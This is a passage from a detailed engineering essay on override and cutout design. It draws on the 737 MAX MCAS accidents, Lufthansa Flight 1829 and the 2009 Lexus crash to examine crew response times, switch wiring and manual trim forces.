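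The FAA published a draft revision of its main circular on system safety assessments in December 2022 and issued the final version in 2024. In February 2024, an FAA-funded literature review by researchers at the US transport department's Volpe Center still listed the assessment of manufacturers' assumed response times and error rates as a research gap. GAMA's working group followed in December with *Predictive Flightcrew Human Error Analysis* (2024), which it submitted to the FAA and three other regulators. More than four years after A-19-13, regulators and manufacturers were still working out how to check an assumed response time like Boeing's four seconds. The NTSB tracks whether each recommendation is open or closed, so its current status can be checked there.

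Cardosi, Yahoodik and Lennertz (2024) also warn, in their Volpe review *Human Factors Information and Processes*, against looking for a better number to replace the old one. The more specific a finding is, such as a response time in seconds for one situation, the less it applies to other situations. Even crews who met the same fault on the same aircraft model responded very differently.

### Three crews with the same fault

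Lion Air Flight 043 flew the evening before Flight 610, in the same aircraft and with the same faulty sensor readings. All three crews below had an active stick shaker and conflicting airspeed and altitude readings before MCAS activated.

| | Lion Air 043 | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian 302 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Difference between the two sensors | About 20 degrees | About 20 degrees | About 59 degrees |
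| First MCAS movement | 10 seconds | 10 seconds | 9 seconds |
| Use of thumb switches | Countered several movements | Countered more than 20, the last few only partly | Left most of the first movement uncorrected |
| Cutout switches | Used, reversed, then used again | Never used | Used after 38 seconds, later reversed |
| Pilots in the cockpit | Three | Two | Two |
| Information about MCAS | None | None | Sent to airlines four months earlier |
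| Outcome | Landed at destination | Crashed, 189 dead | Crashed, 157 dead |

None of the crews used the cutout switches during the first activation. Flight 043's crew completed three checklists, for unreliable airspeed, disagreeing altitudes and a runaway stabilizer. Boeing was counting on crews to use the runaway stabilizer checklist, but this crew reached it only after they had countered several activations with the thumb switches.

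The third pilot makes their success harder to interpret. He was travelling in the cockpit and had no flying duties, so he could watch the trim wheel and think about it while the other two flew. A designer can't count on a third pilot, because an airliner normally has two.

After landing, Flight 043's captain reported the airspeed and altitude messages and a warning light to an engineer. Indonesia's final accident report criticised the lack of any record that the stick shaker had activated or that the crew had used the runaway procedure. The next crew therefore didn't have the most useful information from Flight 043.

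The crew of Flight 610 never used the cutout switches, but they kept control for much longer than Flight 302's crew. After two MCAS movements they extended the flaps, which stopped MCAS for almost two minutes because it worked only with the flaps up. When they retracted the flaps, the movements resumed. The recorder shows more than 20 further movements over six minutes, which the pilots kept countering with the thumb switches. The captain eventually handed the controls to the first officer, whose trim inputs were too short to undo the last few movements.

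Flight 610 shows why a designer shouldn't record only whether a crew responded. This crew responded each time MCAS activated, and might have passed by the usual measure of reaction time. But they had to keep responding for as long as MCAS kept running, while also dealing with an airspeed problem. A person can often repeat a corrective action dozens of times, but a few incomplete corrections are enough to leave the aircraft badly out of trim.

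The crew's response time on Flight 302 depends on which action is counted as the response. The captain pulled on the column during the first activation and made a short trim input 12 to 14 seconds after the activation began. The crew used the cutout switches 38 seconds after it began. Counting the earliest action would make the crew look quick, but neither the pull nor the trim input stopped the fault from coming back.

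Each extra second of MCAS movement adds turns of the trim wheel to the recovery, so an assessor who underestimates the time to respond also underestimates the time to recover.

The Ethiopian crew used the cutout switches within 38 seconds. The bulletins about MCAS may have helped them act that quickly, but it isn't clear how much of the material either pilot had absorbed, and three crews are too few to separate the effect of information from the effects of other differences between them.

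### What surprise does to a practised response

Researchers usually distinguish startle, a brief reflex triggered by something sudden and intense, from surprise, which comes from a mismatch between what a person expects and what happens. Surprise can last until the person has worked out a new explanation, and it is probably the larger source of delay in using an override.

Casner, Geven and Williams (2013), in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, tested 18 airline pilots in a simulator on three emergencies that airline pilots have to practise: an aerodynamic stall, wind shear near the ground and an engine failure on take-off. Each pilot faced the emergencies as presented in training and again in less predictable circumstances. The pilots responded appropriately and in much the same way to the familiar versions, but their responses were less appropriate and varied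 greatly when the events came unexpectedly.

The wider variation in response times should concern designers more than a slower average would, because an override path has to work for the slow crews. Those crews will not stand out in a test where everyone knows what is coming.

In *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) had twenty airline pilots recover from a stall in a moving simulator, once when they expected it and once when they did not. The pilots had more trouble following the steps of the recovery procedure when the stall surprised them. The same pilots used the same trained skill both times, so a lack of ability does not explain the difference.

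Boeing relied on a similar trained response. The runaway-stabilizer procedure consists of memory items, steps that pilots learn by heart so they can act without opening a checklist. Memorising the steps saves time once the pilot knows which procedure to use, but it helps much less with recognising the problem. The experiments suggest that predictable training gives pilots little practice at that.

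Pilots who have memorised a procedure will still be slow to start it if the situation doesn't look like the one they learned it for. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA removed a reference to MCAS from its draft emergency directive because it wanted pilots to recognise a runaway stabilizer instead of troubleshooting an unfamiliar system. That made some sense, since the cutout switches stop the motor whatever is commanding it. But the directive listed nine possible effects of a failed sensor, and most of them had nothing directly to do with trim. Mica Endsley, a human factors specialist and former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that the list did not point clearly enough to MCAS. She also said that the signs differed significantly from those of a runaway stabilizer, which slowed diagnosis.

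These results don't show how long pilots would take to use the cutout switches, because neither experiment tested a runaway stabilizer or a fault that stops for five seconds and starts again. The pilots also knew they were in a simulator, where even a surprising event is less alarming than it would be with passengers on board. Airlines practise engine failures and stalls much more often than stabilizer faults. If pilots respond unevenly to emergencies they know well, it would be optimistic to assume a faster or more consistent response to one they rarely see.

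Training can probably narrow the gap. Casner and colleagues recommended that pilots practise recognising an event and choosing a response, as well as carrying it out. In a later experiment, *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events* (2018), Landman and colleagues found that pilots who had practised with unpredictable and varied faults handled a new fault better than pilots whose practice was predictable. An airline could train pilots for a stabilizer fault in this way by introducing it during another problem, with the stick shaker running and no hint in the briefing.

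A design response time of four seconds is defensible only for an alert pilot facing one obvious fault. A designer who relies on the crew to stop a fault needs to know how long a slow crew facing the full set of alerts takes to reach the action that stops the fault from returning. If the aircraft can't survive that long, the designer has to slow or limit the automatic system, or make it less likely to fail, rather than count on pilots to respond faster.

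## Deciding what an off switch disconnects and how it is operated

Automatic functions often share a motor with other functions, as MCAS does with the autopilot and the pilots' thumb switches, so the designer of an off switch has to choose what it disconnects. If it disconnects only the faulty function, the others keep working, but the operator has to know which function is at fault. Cutting the motor's power requires no diagnosis, but it stops all the functions, and the operator then has to do the motor's work by hand.

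### The two cutout switches before and after the MAX

Boeing kept the 737's pair of cutout switches on the MAX but changed what they do. The company declined to describe the change in detail. Baker and Gates (2019), in *Boeing altered key switches in 737 Max cockpit*, worked it out from flight manuals, and the FAA later described it the same way.

| Switch set to CUTOUT | Earlier 737s | 737 MAX |
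| --- | --- | --- |
| Left only | Thumb switches stop working; automatic trim continues | All electric trim stops |
| Right only | Automatic trim stops; thumb switches still work | All electric trim stops |
| Both | All electric trim stops | All electric trim stops |

Boeing explained that crews had always had to set both switches for a runaway stabilizer, so the new wiring matched the procedure. It kept two switches so that the controls would be familiar to crews from earlier models. That explains why Boeing thought crews would lose nothing, but not how they would benefit. One possible benefit is redundancy, because Boeing wired the MAX's switches in series and either one can open the circuit if the other fails to.

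Few pilots would have known about the change. When the MAX entered service, the FAA's list of differences from the previous model mentioned only new wording on the switch panel.

Peter Lemme, a former Boeing flight-controls engineer, argues that the old wiring would have saved Flight 302. He says that with it, Boeing could have told pilots after the Lion Air crash to use only the right-hand switch, which would have disabled MCAS but kept their thumb switches working. KUOW's *Old 737 switch could have saved Ethiopian flight, engineer says* reports Boeing's reply that the correct procedure had always been to use both switches, however they were wired.

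Boeing's reply is right about the moment when the crew first used the switches. With the old wiring and the existing checklist, they would still have set both switches to cutout and lost electric trim. So Lemme's proposal needed a new instruction as well as the old wiring.

His argument is stronger for the moment, two and a half minutes later, when the crew turned the power back on. With separate circuits, they could have restored the thumb switches and left automatic trim off, which would have prevented MCAS's final movement. But they would have had to know that MCAS was on the circuit labelled "AUTO PILOT", even though the autopilot was off at the time. They would also have had to trim for much longer than they did. Lemme told Baker and Gates that he had no doubt the aircraft would have been fine, but the recordings don't support that certainty. The old wiring would have given the crew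 more time to use the thumb switches, but they might not have used it well.

Doug Moss, an aviation consultant and former airline pilot, defends the simpler arrangement because when pilots are pulling on the column with 80 to 100 pounds of force, "your troubleshooting techniques are very weak". A 737 test pilot and a spokesman for the American Airlines pilots' union could not think of any procedure that used only one of the switches. A crew choosing between the switches in an emergency would therefore have been doing something they had never practised.

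A designer can get much of the benefit of both arrangements by making stopping and restoring separate steps. One simple action cuts all power to the motor. Once the aircraft is steady, a second control restores only the manual electric trim. The earlier 737's switches could do this, although no procedure used them this way. Restoring the electric trim would not help if the fault were in the motor or the thumb-switch circuit, so the crew would have to watch the trim wheel as they restored power and be ready to cut it again.

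After the crashes, many people asked the FAA to require the old wiring or a dedicated MCAS switch. The FAA refused both because the new software turns MCAS off for the rest of the flight if the two angle-of-attack sensors differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time. The pilots don't have to touch the cutout switches, so they can still use the thumb switches for electric trim. This is a sensible way to handle a faulty sensor, since software can compare two readings much faster than a pilot can, but it only helps with faults the software detects. For any other runaway, the crew still have to use the cutout switches and lose electric trim.

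The cutout switches also give pilots little immediate confirmation that they have worked, because no message appears when a pilot sets them. Caution lights come on later, when a flight control computer next commands trim and detects that the motor has not responded. A crew could easily mistake those lights for a new fault, so training needs to cover what the lights mean after a cutout.

### Why pulling the column did not stop MCAS

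The 737's column cutout is an override that pilots can use without choosing a switch. It interrupts nose-down trim when the pilot pulls back and nose-up trim when the pilot pushes forward. Boeing disabled it while MCAS was running, because a pilot's pull would otherwise have cancelled MCAS every time.

A pilot who pulls back on the column may want to raise the nose further or to stop the stabilizer. Column cutout handles every pull as an attempt to stop the stabilizer. While MCAS was running, however, pulling did not stop it, no matter how hard the pilot pulled. Column cutout worked again as soon as MCAS paused, but by then the stabilizer was no longer moving.

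According to the news site HeraldNet, Boeing alerted pilots to this more than a week after the Lion Air crash, and pilots the site interviewed knew of no earlier notice.

Without column cutout, crews needed a more specific technique. The FAA now acknowledges that safe flight after an MCAS fault depended on pilots either using electric trim in "large continuous commands" instead of several short ones, or completing the runaway procedure relatively quickly. Pilots pull back on the column without being taught to, but they are much less likely to hold a trim switch for 20 seconds unless someone has told them why it matters.

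The redesigned MCAS still disables column cutout while it runs. The FAA accepted this because the two flight control computers now check each other and stop erroneous trim commands. A member of the public pointed out that a hardware fault could still disable column cutout during an ordinary runaway. The FAA answered that the software monitors the signal that disables the cutout and that airlines must check the signal periodically. Any automatic function that can suspend an override needs similar protection, because a fault could suspend the override when it is needed.

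### Lufthansa 1829, where there was no switch for the fault

An Airbus crew had a similar problem four years before the first MAX crash, but had no switch intended for it. On 5 November 2014, Lufthansa Flight 1829, an Airbus A321 with 109 people on board, was climbing after leaving Bilbao in Spain. Two of its three angle-of-attack sensors froze in position at about 19,500 feet, according to the *Interim Report* (2015) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency.

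The A321's flight control computers lower the nose if the angle of attack exceeds a limit, which falls as the aircraft approaches the speed of sound. The frozen sensors kept reporting about 4.5 degrees, which was below the limit at first. As the aircraft climbed and accelerated, the limit fell to 4.2 degrees, and the false reading triggered a nose-down command.

The protection took effect when the co-pilot disengaged the autopilot near 31,000 feet. He pulled the sidestick back as far as three-quarters of its travel, but the aircraft continued to descend, eventually at 4,000 feet a minute. The captain took over about 45 seconds after the autopilot was disengaged and pulled the stick fully back, which levelled the aircraft at about 27,000 feet. He then had to keep the stick roughly two-thirds of the way back to hold that altitude.

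Having three sensors did not help. The computers compared all three and rejected the one that was still moving normally, because the two frozen ones agreed.

The crew found no procedure in their handbook that fitted. They reset two of the flight control computers, which changed nothing. They also exchanged text messages with the airline's technicians, who first suggested turning off the third air data unit, which was connected to the working sensor. That had no effect because the computers were already ignoring the unit, so the crew turned it back on. Later the technicians worked out that the first two sensors had probably frozen, and suggested that turning off the second unit might be enough.

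With the third unit already rejected, the computers had only one source left, so they changed to Alternate Law, a mode with fewer protections. About 55 minutes after the co-pilot disengaged the autopilot, the nose-down command stopped and the captain no longer had to hold the stick back. The crew could use the autopilot again and landed safely.

They had overridden the computers by cutting off their data until the function causing the problem shut down. Few crews would think of this under pressure. It was only possible here because the captain could hold the aircraft level for as long as he needed to, at an altitude that left plenty of time to ask for help. The pilots of Flight 302 had less than four minutes from the first MCAS movement to the end of the recordings.

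On 8 December, Airbus sent operators a procedure for crews facing the same fault, which was to turn off two of the three air data units and so put the aircraft into Alternate Law. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) made the procedure mandatory the next day and required airlines to inform crews before their next flight. Airbus also warned that even pulling the stick fully back might not stop the nose from dropping, so a crew in different conditions might not have been able to hold the aircraft level while they worked out what to do.

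The procedure turned a long diagnosis into a short action, but it also removed some other protections and two sources of air data. It was temporary, and EASA (2015) replaced the emergency directive with one about replacing the sensors.

### Silencing a false stall warning

A false alarm can obstruct an override without moving any part of the aircraft. On Flight 302, the captain's stick shaker ran almost continuously while the crew tried to control the nose. The MAX had no switch to turn it off, so the crew could silence it only by pulling its circuit breaker, on a panel behind the pilots.

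Regulators disagreed about whether crews should pull the stick shaker's circuit breaker. EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) describes simulator tests which confirmed that the original procedure for unreliable airspeed gave crews too much work. EASA therefore had the procedure revised to let crews pull the breaker. To help them find it, EASA's *Airworthiness Directive AD No.: 2021-0039* (2021) required a coloured cap on each stick shaker breaker before the aircraft's next flight.

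The FAA also tested a procedure for pulling the breakers but decided against it. Not every pilot could reach them conveniently from a normal seated position, the extra steps lengthened an already long checklist, and pulling the wrong breaker could create another hazard. The FAA considered a false stick shaker distracting, but thought the aircraft remained controllable and the remaining workload was acceptable with the new MCAS software.

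Both agencies had a point. A coloured cap makes a pilot less likely to pull the wrong breaker, but it doesn't make the breaker any easier to reach. Leaving the shaker running avoids both problems, but leaves the crew with a loud distraction while they are trying to think.

A switch within reach solves more of the problem, and Canada's regulator required Boeing to develop one. Aviation Week's *Boeing 737-10 Safety Changes Unveiled As Flight Tests Ramp Up* reported that test aircraft had the new switches in front of the captain's seat. Turning off the stick shaker, by switch or breaker, also removes extra resistance that the 737 adds to the column near a stall. The lighter column helps the pilot in a false alarm, but in a real stall the crew would lose both warnings, so they need a reliable way to tell that the alarm is false before turning the shaker off.

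According to Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026), the switch is a backup to new software that checks whether each angle-of-attack sensor is behaving plausibly. The engineers reviewed several million flight records and say the software would have caught every sensor failure they found. That is good evidence about past failures, but the switch is there in case the software misses a future one.

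US law will now bring the change to the whole MAX fleet, requiring every aircraft to have a way to silence both stall and overspeed warnings. The deadlines run from the certification of the 737-10, the largest MAX, according to the FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025). The FAA has since certified the 737-10, and AVweb's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* gives the resulting deadlines as October 2027 for newly built aircraft and October 2029 for those already flying.

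### The 2009 Lexus crash

On 28 August 2009, an off-duty California Highway Patrol officer named Mark Saylor was driving his family near San Diego in a Lexus ES 350 on loan from a dealer. The car accelerated to more than 100 miles an hour and he could not slow it down. A passenger called emergency services and said they had no brakes. The crash killed all four people in the car. Investigators concluded that a rubber floor mat made for a different Lexus model had probably trapped the accelerator pedal.

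Saylor had three ways to override the engine: switching it off, shifting into neutral and braking.

The car had a start button instead of a key. A brief press stopped the engine when the car was parked, but the driver had to hold the button for about three seconds when it was moving. The delay prevented an accidental touch from shutting down the engine on the road, which would also have removed the power assistance for the steering. But it also meant that the brief press drivers used every day did nothing in an emergency. Someone who presses a button and gets no response will probably press it again, and each new press restarts the three seconds. Nobody knows whether Saylor tried holding the button, but even a driver who knew the rule would have covered about 440 feet at 100 miles an hour while doing so.

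Shifting into neutral would have disconnected the engine from the wheels while leaving the power steering running. The pedal had also stuck for another customer who borrowed the same car a few days earlier. He told investigators that he braked hard, shifted into neutral and stopped safely. But drivers rarely select neutral at speed, so they can't be expected to think of it.

Saylor almost certainly used the brakes, which showed severe heat damage after the crash, but the trapped accelerator had weakened them. Like most petrol cars of its time, the ES 350 used suction from the engine's air intake to multiply the driver's effort on the brake pedal. This suction weakens as the throttle opens, and very little remains when it is fully open. The brake system stores enough for a few presses, but a driver who repeatedly releases and presses the pedal soon uses it up, and the engine does not replace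 it while the throttle is open.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, had already measured the effect on a 2007 ES 350 while investigating earlier complaints about floor mats. A driver could normally stop the car with about 30 pounds of force on the brake pedal. With the throttle held open and the stored suction gone, it took more than 150 pounds, and the stopping distance rose from less than 200 feet to more than 1,000. The US braking standard limits pedal force in tests to about 112 pounds, even when the power assistance has failed.

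The brakes could stop the car in normal use, but the fault that made the driver need them also took away most of their assistance. A designer who tested the brakes and the throttle separately would have missed this. An override should have a power source that the fault cannot affect, or enough power in reserve to stop the machine.

Toyota, which makes Lexus cars, recalled millions of vehicles to replace floor mats and reshape accelerator pedals. On some of them it also added software that cuts engine power if the driver presses the brake while the accelerator is down, and it made this software standard on later models. This was the most useful change for a panicking driver because it is triggered by pressing the brake, which the driver is already doing. Closing the throttle also restores the vacuum that assists the brakes.

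Toyota also changed the button on later models so that drivers can stop a moving car's engine by holding it for about two seconds or pressing it at least three times in quick succession. In 2011 NHTSA proposed that a half-second hold should be enough on every car with a keyless ignition. A shorter hold makes accidental shutdowns more likely, but at 100 miles an hour, a car would travel over 350 feet less during a half-second hold than during a three-second one.

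### Questions to answer before choosing the switch

The designer of an off switch should list everything that depends on the power or data it cuts, including warnings and control forces, and record who or what will do each job afterwards. If a person will do the job, the list should also give the force needed and how long the person can sustain it. The list should cover the conditions that the fault creates, such as a high airspeed or an open throttle, because an override that works on a machine that is working normally may be much weaker when it is needed.

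If the action that switches a system off in an emergency differs from the everyday one, people under stress will probably try the everyday action first. The simplest remedy is to make that action work in an emergency too. Where this would cause too many accidental shutdowns, the designer should at least make repeated attempts count towards stopping the system, and make it clear at once whether the system has stopped. If people never use a control in normal operation, such as a cutout switch or a circuit breaker, they need to practise using it and be able to reach it while still steering or pulling.

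A faulty function should stay off until someone deliberately resets it, even if the power comes back. People turn the power back on to see whether the problem has gone, or because they need something else on the same switch. MCAS came back when the Lion Air crew who landed safely did this, and again when the crew of Flight 302 did. After a sensor disagreement, the new MCAS stays off until maintenance staff have repaired the fault. Even a brief disagreement can disable it for a whole flight, but the FAA accepted this because its tests showed that the MAX can fly and land safely without MCAS.

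## Checking that the hand control can be moved when it is needed

The first officer of Flight 302 tried the trim wheel for about five seconds and reported that it was not working. Investigators later turned the same kind of wheel on a test rig and in a training simulator, and Boeing calculated the force the first officer would have needed to turn his. The Ethiopian bureau's interim report of March 2020 gives the results.

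### Why the wheel gets stiffer

On the ground, a pilot turning the trim wheel has to overcome little more than friction. In flight, air also pushes on the stabilizer, and the pilot has to drive the screw at its front edge against that load. If the stabilizer stays at the same angle to the air, the load grows with the square of the speed, so going from 250 to 340 knots raises it by about 85%.

Mis-trim makes the wheel even harder to turn, largely because of the force pilots apply to the column to compensate. The stabilizer pivots near its rear, with the screw in front of the pivot and the elevator behind it. When a pilot pulls back on the column, the elevator rises and the air pushes the rear of the tail down, which tends to tip the stabilizer's front edge up. But to trim the nose up, the pilot has to wind that edge down. The harder the pilots pull on the column, the more load they have to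 overcome at the wheel.

Aviation Week's *ET302 Interim Report Fingers MAX Flight-Control System, Offers No Analysis* points out that pulling back on the column is a natural reaction to a nose-down command. It is also necessary to keep the aircraft from diving. A nose-down aircraft also gains speed, so if the crew are slow to correct the trim, the speed and the pull on the column may both make the trim wheel harder to turn.

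### Measuring the force on a test rig

In December 2019, investigators from Ethiopia, the United States and France joined FAA and Boeing staff in Seattle to try the wheel on Boeing's flight controls test rig, which reproduces flight loads on the ground.

| Simulated condition | Expected force (pounds) | Recorded force (pounds) | What the participants found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On the ground | 10 | 9.3 | Easy to turn |
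| 250 knots, in trim | 15 | 15 | Harder, but possible with one hand |
| 340 knots, in trim | 21 | 21 | Jerky and a strain, with an effect on speech; 15 turns would be tiring |
| 340 knots, 1.5 units of mis-trim | 35 | 30 to 40 | Impossible with one hand; possible but awkward with two |

The forces in trim rise roughly with the square of the speed. They were 5.7 pounds higher at 250 knots than on the ground, and 11.7 pounds higher at 340 knots.

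The rig could not reproduce the accident because it allowed no more than 1.5 units of mis-trim, and Flight 302 had about 2.5. Boeing calculated a force of 42 to 53 pounds for the seconds when the first officer tried the wheel. At 340 knots, 1.5 units of mis-trim raised the expected force from 21 pounds to 35, or by about 9 pounds per unit. At that rate, 2.5 units would require about 44 pounds, a rough estimate that falls within Boeing's range.

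The close match between expected and recorded forces confirms that the participants felt the forces Boeing had calculated, but it doesn't confirm that a real stabilizer would produce them. No air flows over a rig's stabilizer, so the rig can only apply loads that engineers have already worked out. The investigators' notes compare the rig with an actual aircraft only for the ground condition, where the match was very close.

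Even so, the rig test probably explains the first officer's words. The participants could not turn the wheel with one hand even at a smaller mis-trim than his, and some were surprised by how hard it was. They took "not working" to mean that the wheel was hard to move. A designer who had checked the wheel only on the ground would have recorded about a fifth of the force the first officer needed.

### The simulator grades

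Investigators had already tried the wheel in July 2019 in a MAX training simulator in Addis Ababa, which they set up with the weight, balance and weather of the accident flight. They trimmed for level flight at 10,000 feet and noted the hands-off stabilizer position at each speed: 6.8 units at 220 knots, 6.2 at 250 and 5.3 at 300. Then they moved the stabilizer nose-down and cut the power to its motor. One pilot held the aircraft level with the column while the other tried to turn the wheel twice. If one pilot could not move it, both tried together.

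The table gives their grades, with the mis-trim in brackets.

| Stabilizer position | 220 knots | 250 knots | 300 knots |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4.5 units | Two turns, with some difficulty (2.3) | Not graded (1.7) | Not graded (0.8) |
| 3.5 units | Great difficulty, two turns not completed (3.3) | Not graded (2.7) | Not graded (1.8) |
| 2.5 units | Barely movable, one turn not completed (4.3) | Not movable (3.7) | Not movable (2.8) |
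| Turns needed to correct the mis-trim from 2.5 units | 65 | 56 | 42 |

These grades are the pilots' judgments, and the simulator was imprecise. The rig's wheel felt similar to the simulator's on the ground and at 250 knots in trim, but it was harder to turn at 340 knots. A pilot who had practised in the simulator could therefore have expected the wheel to turn more easily at high speed than Boeing's figures predict.

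The table also shows a drawback to the advice to slow down. As an aircraft slows, it needs more nose-up trim to fly hands-off, so a stuck stabilizer becomes further out of trim. With the stabilizer at 2.5 units, slowing from 300 knots to 220 raised the mis-trim from 2.8 units to 4.3 and added more than 20 turns of the wheel. The wheel became easier to turn, but only from "not movable" to "barely movable". Reducing thrust on Flight 302 would still have helped, if only by stopping the speed from rising further, but it would probably not have made the wheel easy to turn.

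### Stabilizer position and mis-trim

Accounts of this accident include two different measurements close to 2.5 units. The first is the stabilizer's position, which was about 2.3 units when the first officer tried the wheel and which investigators rounded to 2.5 for the simulator tests. The second is the mis-trim, which was about 2.5 units at the aircraft's speed of 340 knots, so the hands-off position at that speed was about 4.8 units. The two numbers are similar only by coincidence, since at 220 knots a stabilizer at 2.5 units would have been 4.3 units out of trim.

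Aviation Week confused the stabilizer's position with the mis-trim, reporting that the wheel was "not movable" above 220 knots with a mis-trim of 2.5 degrees or more. In the simulator, 2.5 was the stabilizer's position. The pilots could not move the wheel at 250 knots with a mis-trim of 3.7 units, but they could still turn it a little at 220 knots with a mis-trim of 3.3. FlightGlobal distinguished the two, giving 2.5 units as the mis-trim on the accident flight and linking the immovable wheel to the trim setting.

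A designer who relied on the mixed-up version would put the hand control's limit in the wrong place. It is safer to take both numbers from the interim report, or from the chapter on the same tests in the complete final report by the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau.

### How many turns, and how long they take

At 15 turns per unit, correcting Flight 302's mis-trim of 2.5 units would have taken 37.5 turns, which the investigators rounded to 40.

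At two turns a second, a freely turning wheel would take 19 seconds to do this. The rig's participants thought 15 turns at 21 pounds would be tiring, and the first officer needed more than twice as many turns at about twice the force. Nobody would keep up two turns a second under those conditions, and the effort would fall only gradually as the mis-trim was reduced.

Main electric trim would have needed about 12 seconds at the rate the captain achieved during his nine-second input. The motor is not much faster than a freely turning wheel. Its main advantage is that a pilot can run it with one thumb while keeping both hands on the column.

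MCAS could move the stabilizer faster than the crew could move it back. According to the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau, it ran only with the flaps up but used the faster trim rate normally reserved for flight with the flaps down. Each second of MCAS movement took about 1.3 seconds to reverse with the captain's thumb switch, or about four turns of the trim wheel by hand. A pilot who stopped MCAS after four seconds, as Boeing had assumed, would have needed about 16 turns to reverse it. Reversing the first activation on Flight 302 would have taken more than twice as many.

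A pilot's own trimming would not normally create a mis-trim this large at high speed. With the flaps up, the thumb switches stop moving the stabilizer nose-down at 3.85 units, according to Boeing figures in the interim report. That limit is only about one unit from the hands-off position at 340 knots. MCAS drove the stabilizer well past the limit. When an automatic system can push a machine further than its operator can, a test of the hand control has to start from the furthest point the automatic system can reach.

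### Holding the column at the same time

Flight 302's crew pulled the column with an average force of about 94 pounds but held the elevator only about three degrees from neutral. The column was their main means of compensating after MCAS moved the stabilizer, and the false angle-of-attack reading that had triggered MCAS also made the column heavier to pull. The reading set off a function that stiffens the column near a stall, and the feel system was at its maximum pressure from the end of the first MCAS movement.

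The US rule on controllability, 14 CFR 25.143, gives some idea of how much force regulators expect a pilot to manage. For pitch, it allows up to 75 pounds for a short time with two hands on the control wheel, 50 pounds for a short time with one hand, and 10 pounds over a long period. These limits apply to the control column, not the trim wheel, and to the conditions that manufacturers demonstrate for certification. They can be used as a comparison for Flight 302, but not as a test that it failed.

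The average pull on Flight 302 was a quarter above the two-handed limit and more than nine times the long-term limit. If the two pilots shared it equally, each pulled about 47 pounds, which is within the short-term limit but almost five times the long-term one. The long-term limit is the fairer comparison once trimming has failed. Boeing had assumed that crews would trim away heavy column forces almost at once, which they cannot do without working trim.

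The simulator pilots in Addis Ababa tried to fly the aircraft from the point where Flight 302's crew used the cutout switches. When both pulled, they could hold the nose 5 to 10 degrees up, but they described the force as "unbearable" for as long as they had to hold it. They then tried and failed to return for a landing with the stabilizer still at 2.3 units, using only the elevator and manual thrust. This weakens the argument that a crew could have managed after cutout by reducing thrust and pulling. The NTSB's case also included main electric trim, which these attempts did not test.

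In practice, a crew in this position would have to pull the column and crank the trim wheel at the same time. In Boeing's draft training material for the revised MAX, distributed in June 2020, each pilot turns the wheel with one hand and flies with the other, according to Aviation Week's *Concerns Expressed Over 737 MAX Redundancy, Manual Trim*. If Flight 302's pilots had done this and shared both loads evenly, each would have been pulling the column with one hand at about 47 pounds, close to the one-handed short-term limit, and turning the wheel with the other at 21 to 27 pounds. That wheel force is at least as high as the one that made the rig's participants strain to speak, and they were not also pulling on a control column.

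An override path can therefore fail even if a person could perform each of its actions separately. A designer has to add up what each hand must do at the same moment during the fault. The Lexus driver faced a similar problem, because the trapped accelerator had made the brake pedal much harder to press.

### Unloading the stabilizer

Since pulling the column stiffens the wheel, a crew can loosen the wheel by pulling less. Boeing once taught a procedure for this, which it called the "roller coaster" technique:

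1. The pilots pull the nose up as far as they can, to gain height.
2. They relax the column, which takes the elevator's load off the stabilizer.
3. As the nose falls, one of them turns the trim wheel quickly in the nose-up direction.
4. Before the descent becomes too steep, they pull the nose up again and repeat.

Each cycle removes some of the mis-trim, so the next pull should need less force. But the aircraft loses height whenever the pilots stop pulling.

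Boeing included the technique in manuals for the 707 and the first 737s. The Air Current's *vestigal design issue clouds 737 max crash investigations* quotes training material from the early 1980s that recommended the technique by name for use when other methods failed. The 737 training manual in use at the time of the crashes said only that in extreme cases pilots might need to "aerodynamically relieve the airloads". A pilot who had never heard of the technique would have had to work out from that phrase that they should let the nose drop.

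*Ethiopian MAX Crash Simulator Scenario Stuns Pilots*, a thread on the pilots' forum PPRuNe, quotes and summarises a May 2019 Aviation Week article about a simulator session in which a US-based MAX crew tried to recover from a mis-trim like Flight 302's. The crew started at 10,000 feet and 250 knots with the stabilizer at about 2 units. The captain had to pull hard to stay level, and the first officer could not complete one turn of the trim wheel. They regained control using the roller coaster technique, but descended to 2,000 feet in the process.

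Flight 302 was only about 6,200 feet above the airfield when the crew restored power to the motor, so it did not have 8,000 feet to lose. It was also flying nearly 100 knots faster than the simulated aircraft. One of the pilots in the session thought the situation would not be survivable at 350 knots below 5,000 feet.

That result comes from one session, and a crew who had practised the technique might lose much less height. The same pilot saw it as a reason to rehearse manual trim. But the technique loses some height even when well practised, so it suits a fault in cruise far better than a nose-down fault soon after take-off, when the crew has the least height to spare.

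The Allied Pilots Association, which represents American Airlines pilots, proposed a gentler version for the revised checklist. If slowing down did not free the wheel, the pilots would slowly relax their pull on the column until they could turn the wheel. The union and the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA) wanted Boeing to put such instructions back in the manual, according to Aviation Week's *Input On Proposed MAX Changes Spotlight Broader 737 Fleet Issues*. Boeing had proposed only a general note telling pilots to consider reducing their speed, and ALPA objected that the note did not say by how much. The simulator grades suggest that a single target speed would be hard to choose, because a slower aircraft has a lighter wheel but a larger mis-trim to correct.

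### Objections to relying on the wheel

Pilots' unions and foreign regulators raised wider objections in 2020, when the FAA asked for comments on its conditions for returning the MAX to service. The British Airline Pilots' Association (BALPA) opposed any procedure that might need both pilots at the wheel. Airlines train one pilot to fly while the other works through the checklist, and BALPA argued that "no flight control system should require both pilots to operate it at any stage". ALPA made the same point and wanted Boeing to change the design unless the company could show that situations needing two pilots at the wheel were extremely improbable.

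BALPA also complained about the size of the wheel. Boeing had made it smaller on newer 737s to create room for larger displays, and pilots now needed about 15 turns per unit where the 737 Classic, the generation from the 1980s and 1990s, had needed about 10. The extra turns certainly cost time. Whether they also cost strength is less clear. For the same load on the stabilizer, and ignoring friction,

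force on the new handle ÷ force on the old handle = (10 × old radius) ÷ (15 × new radius).

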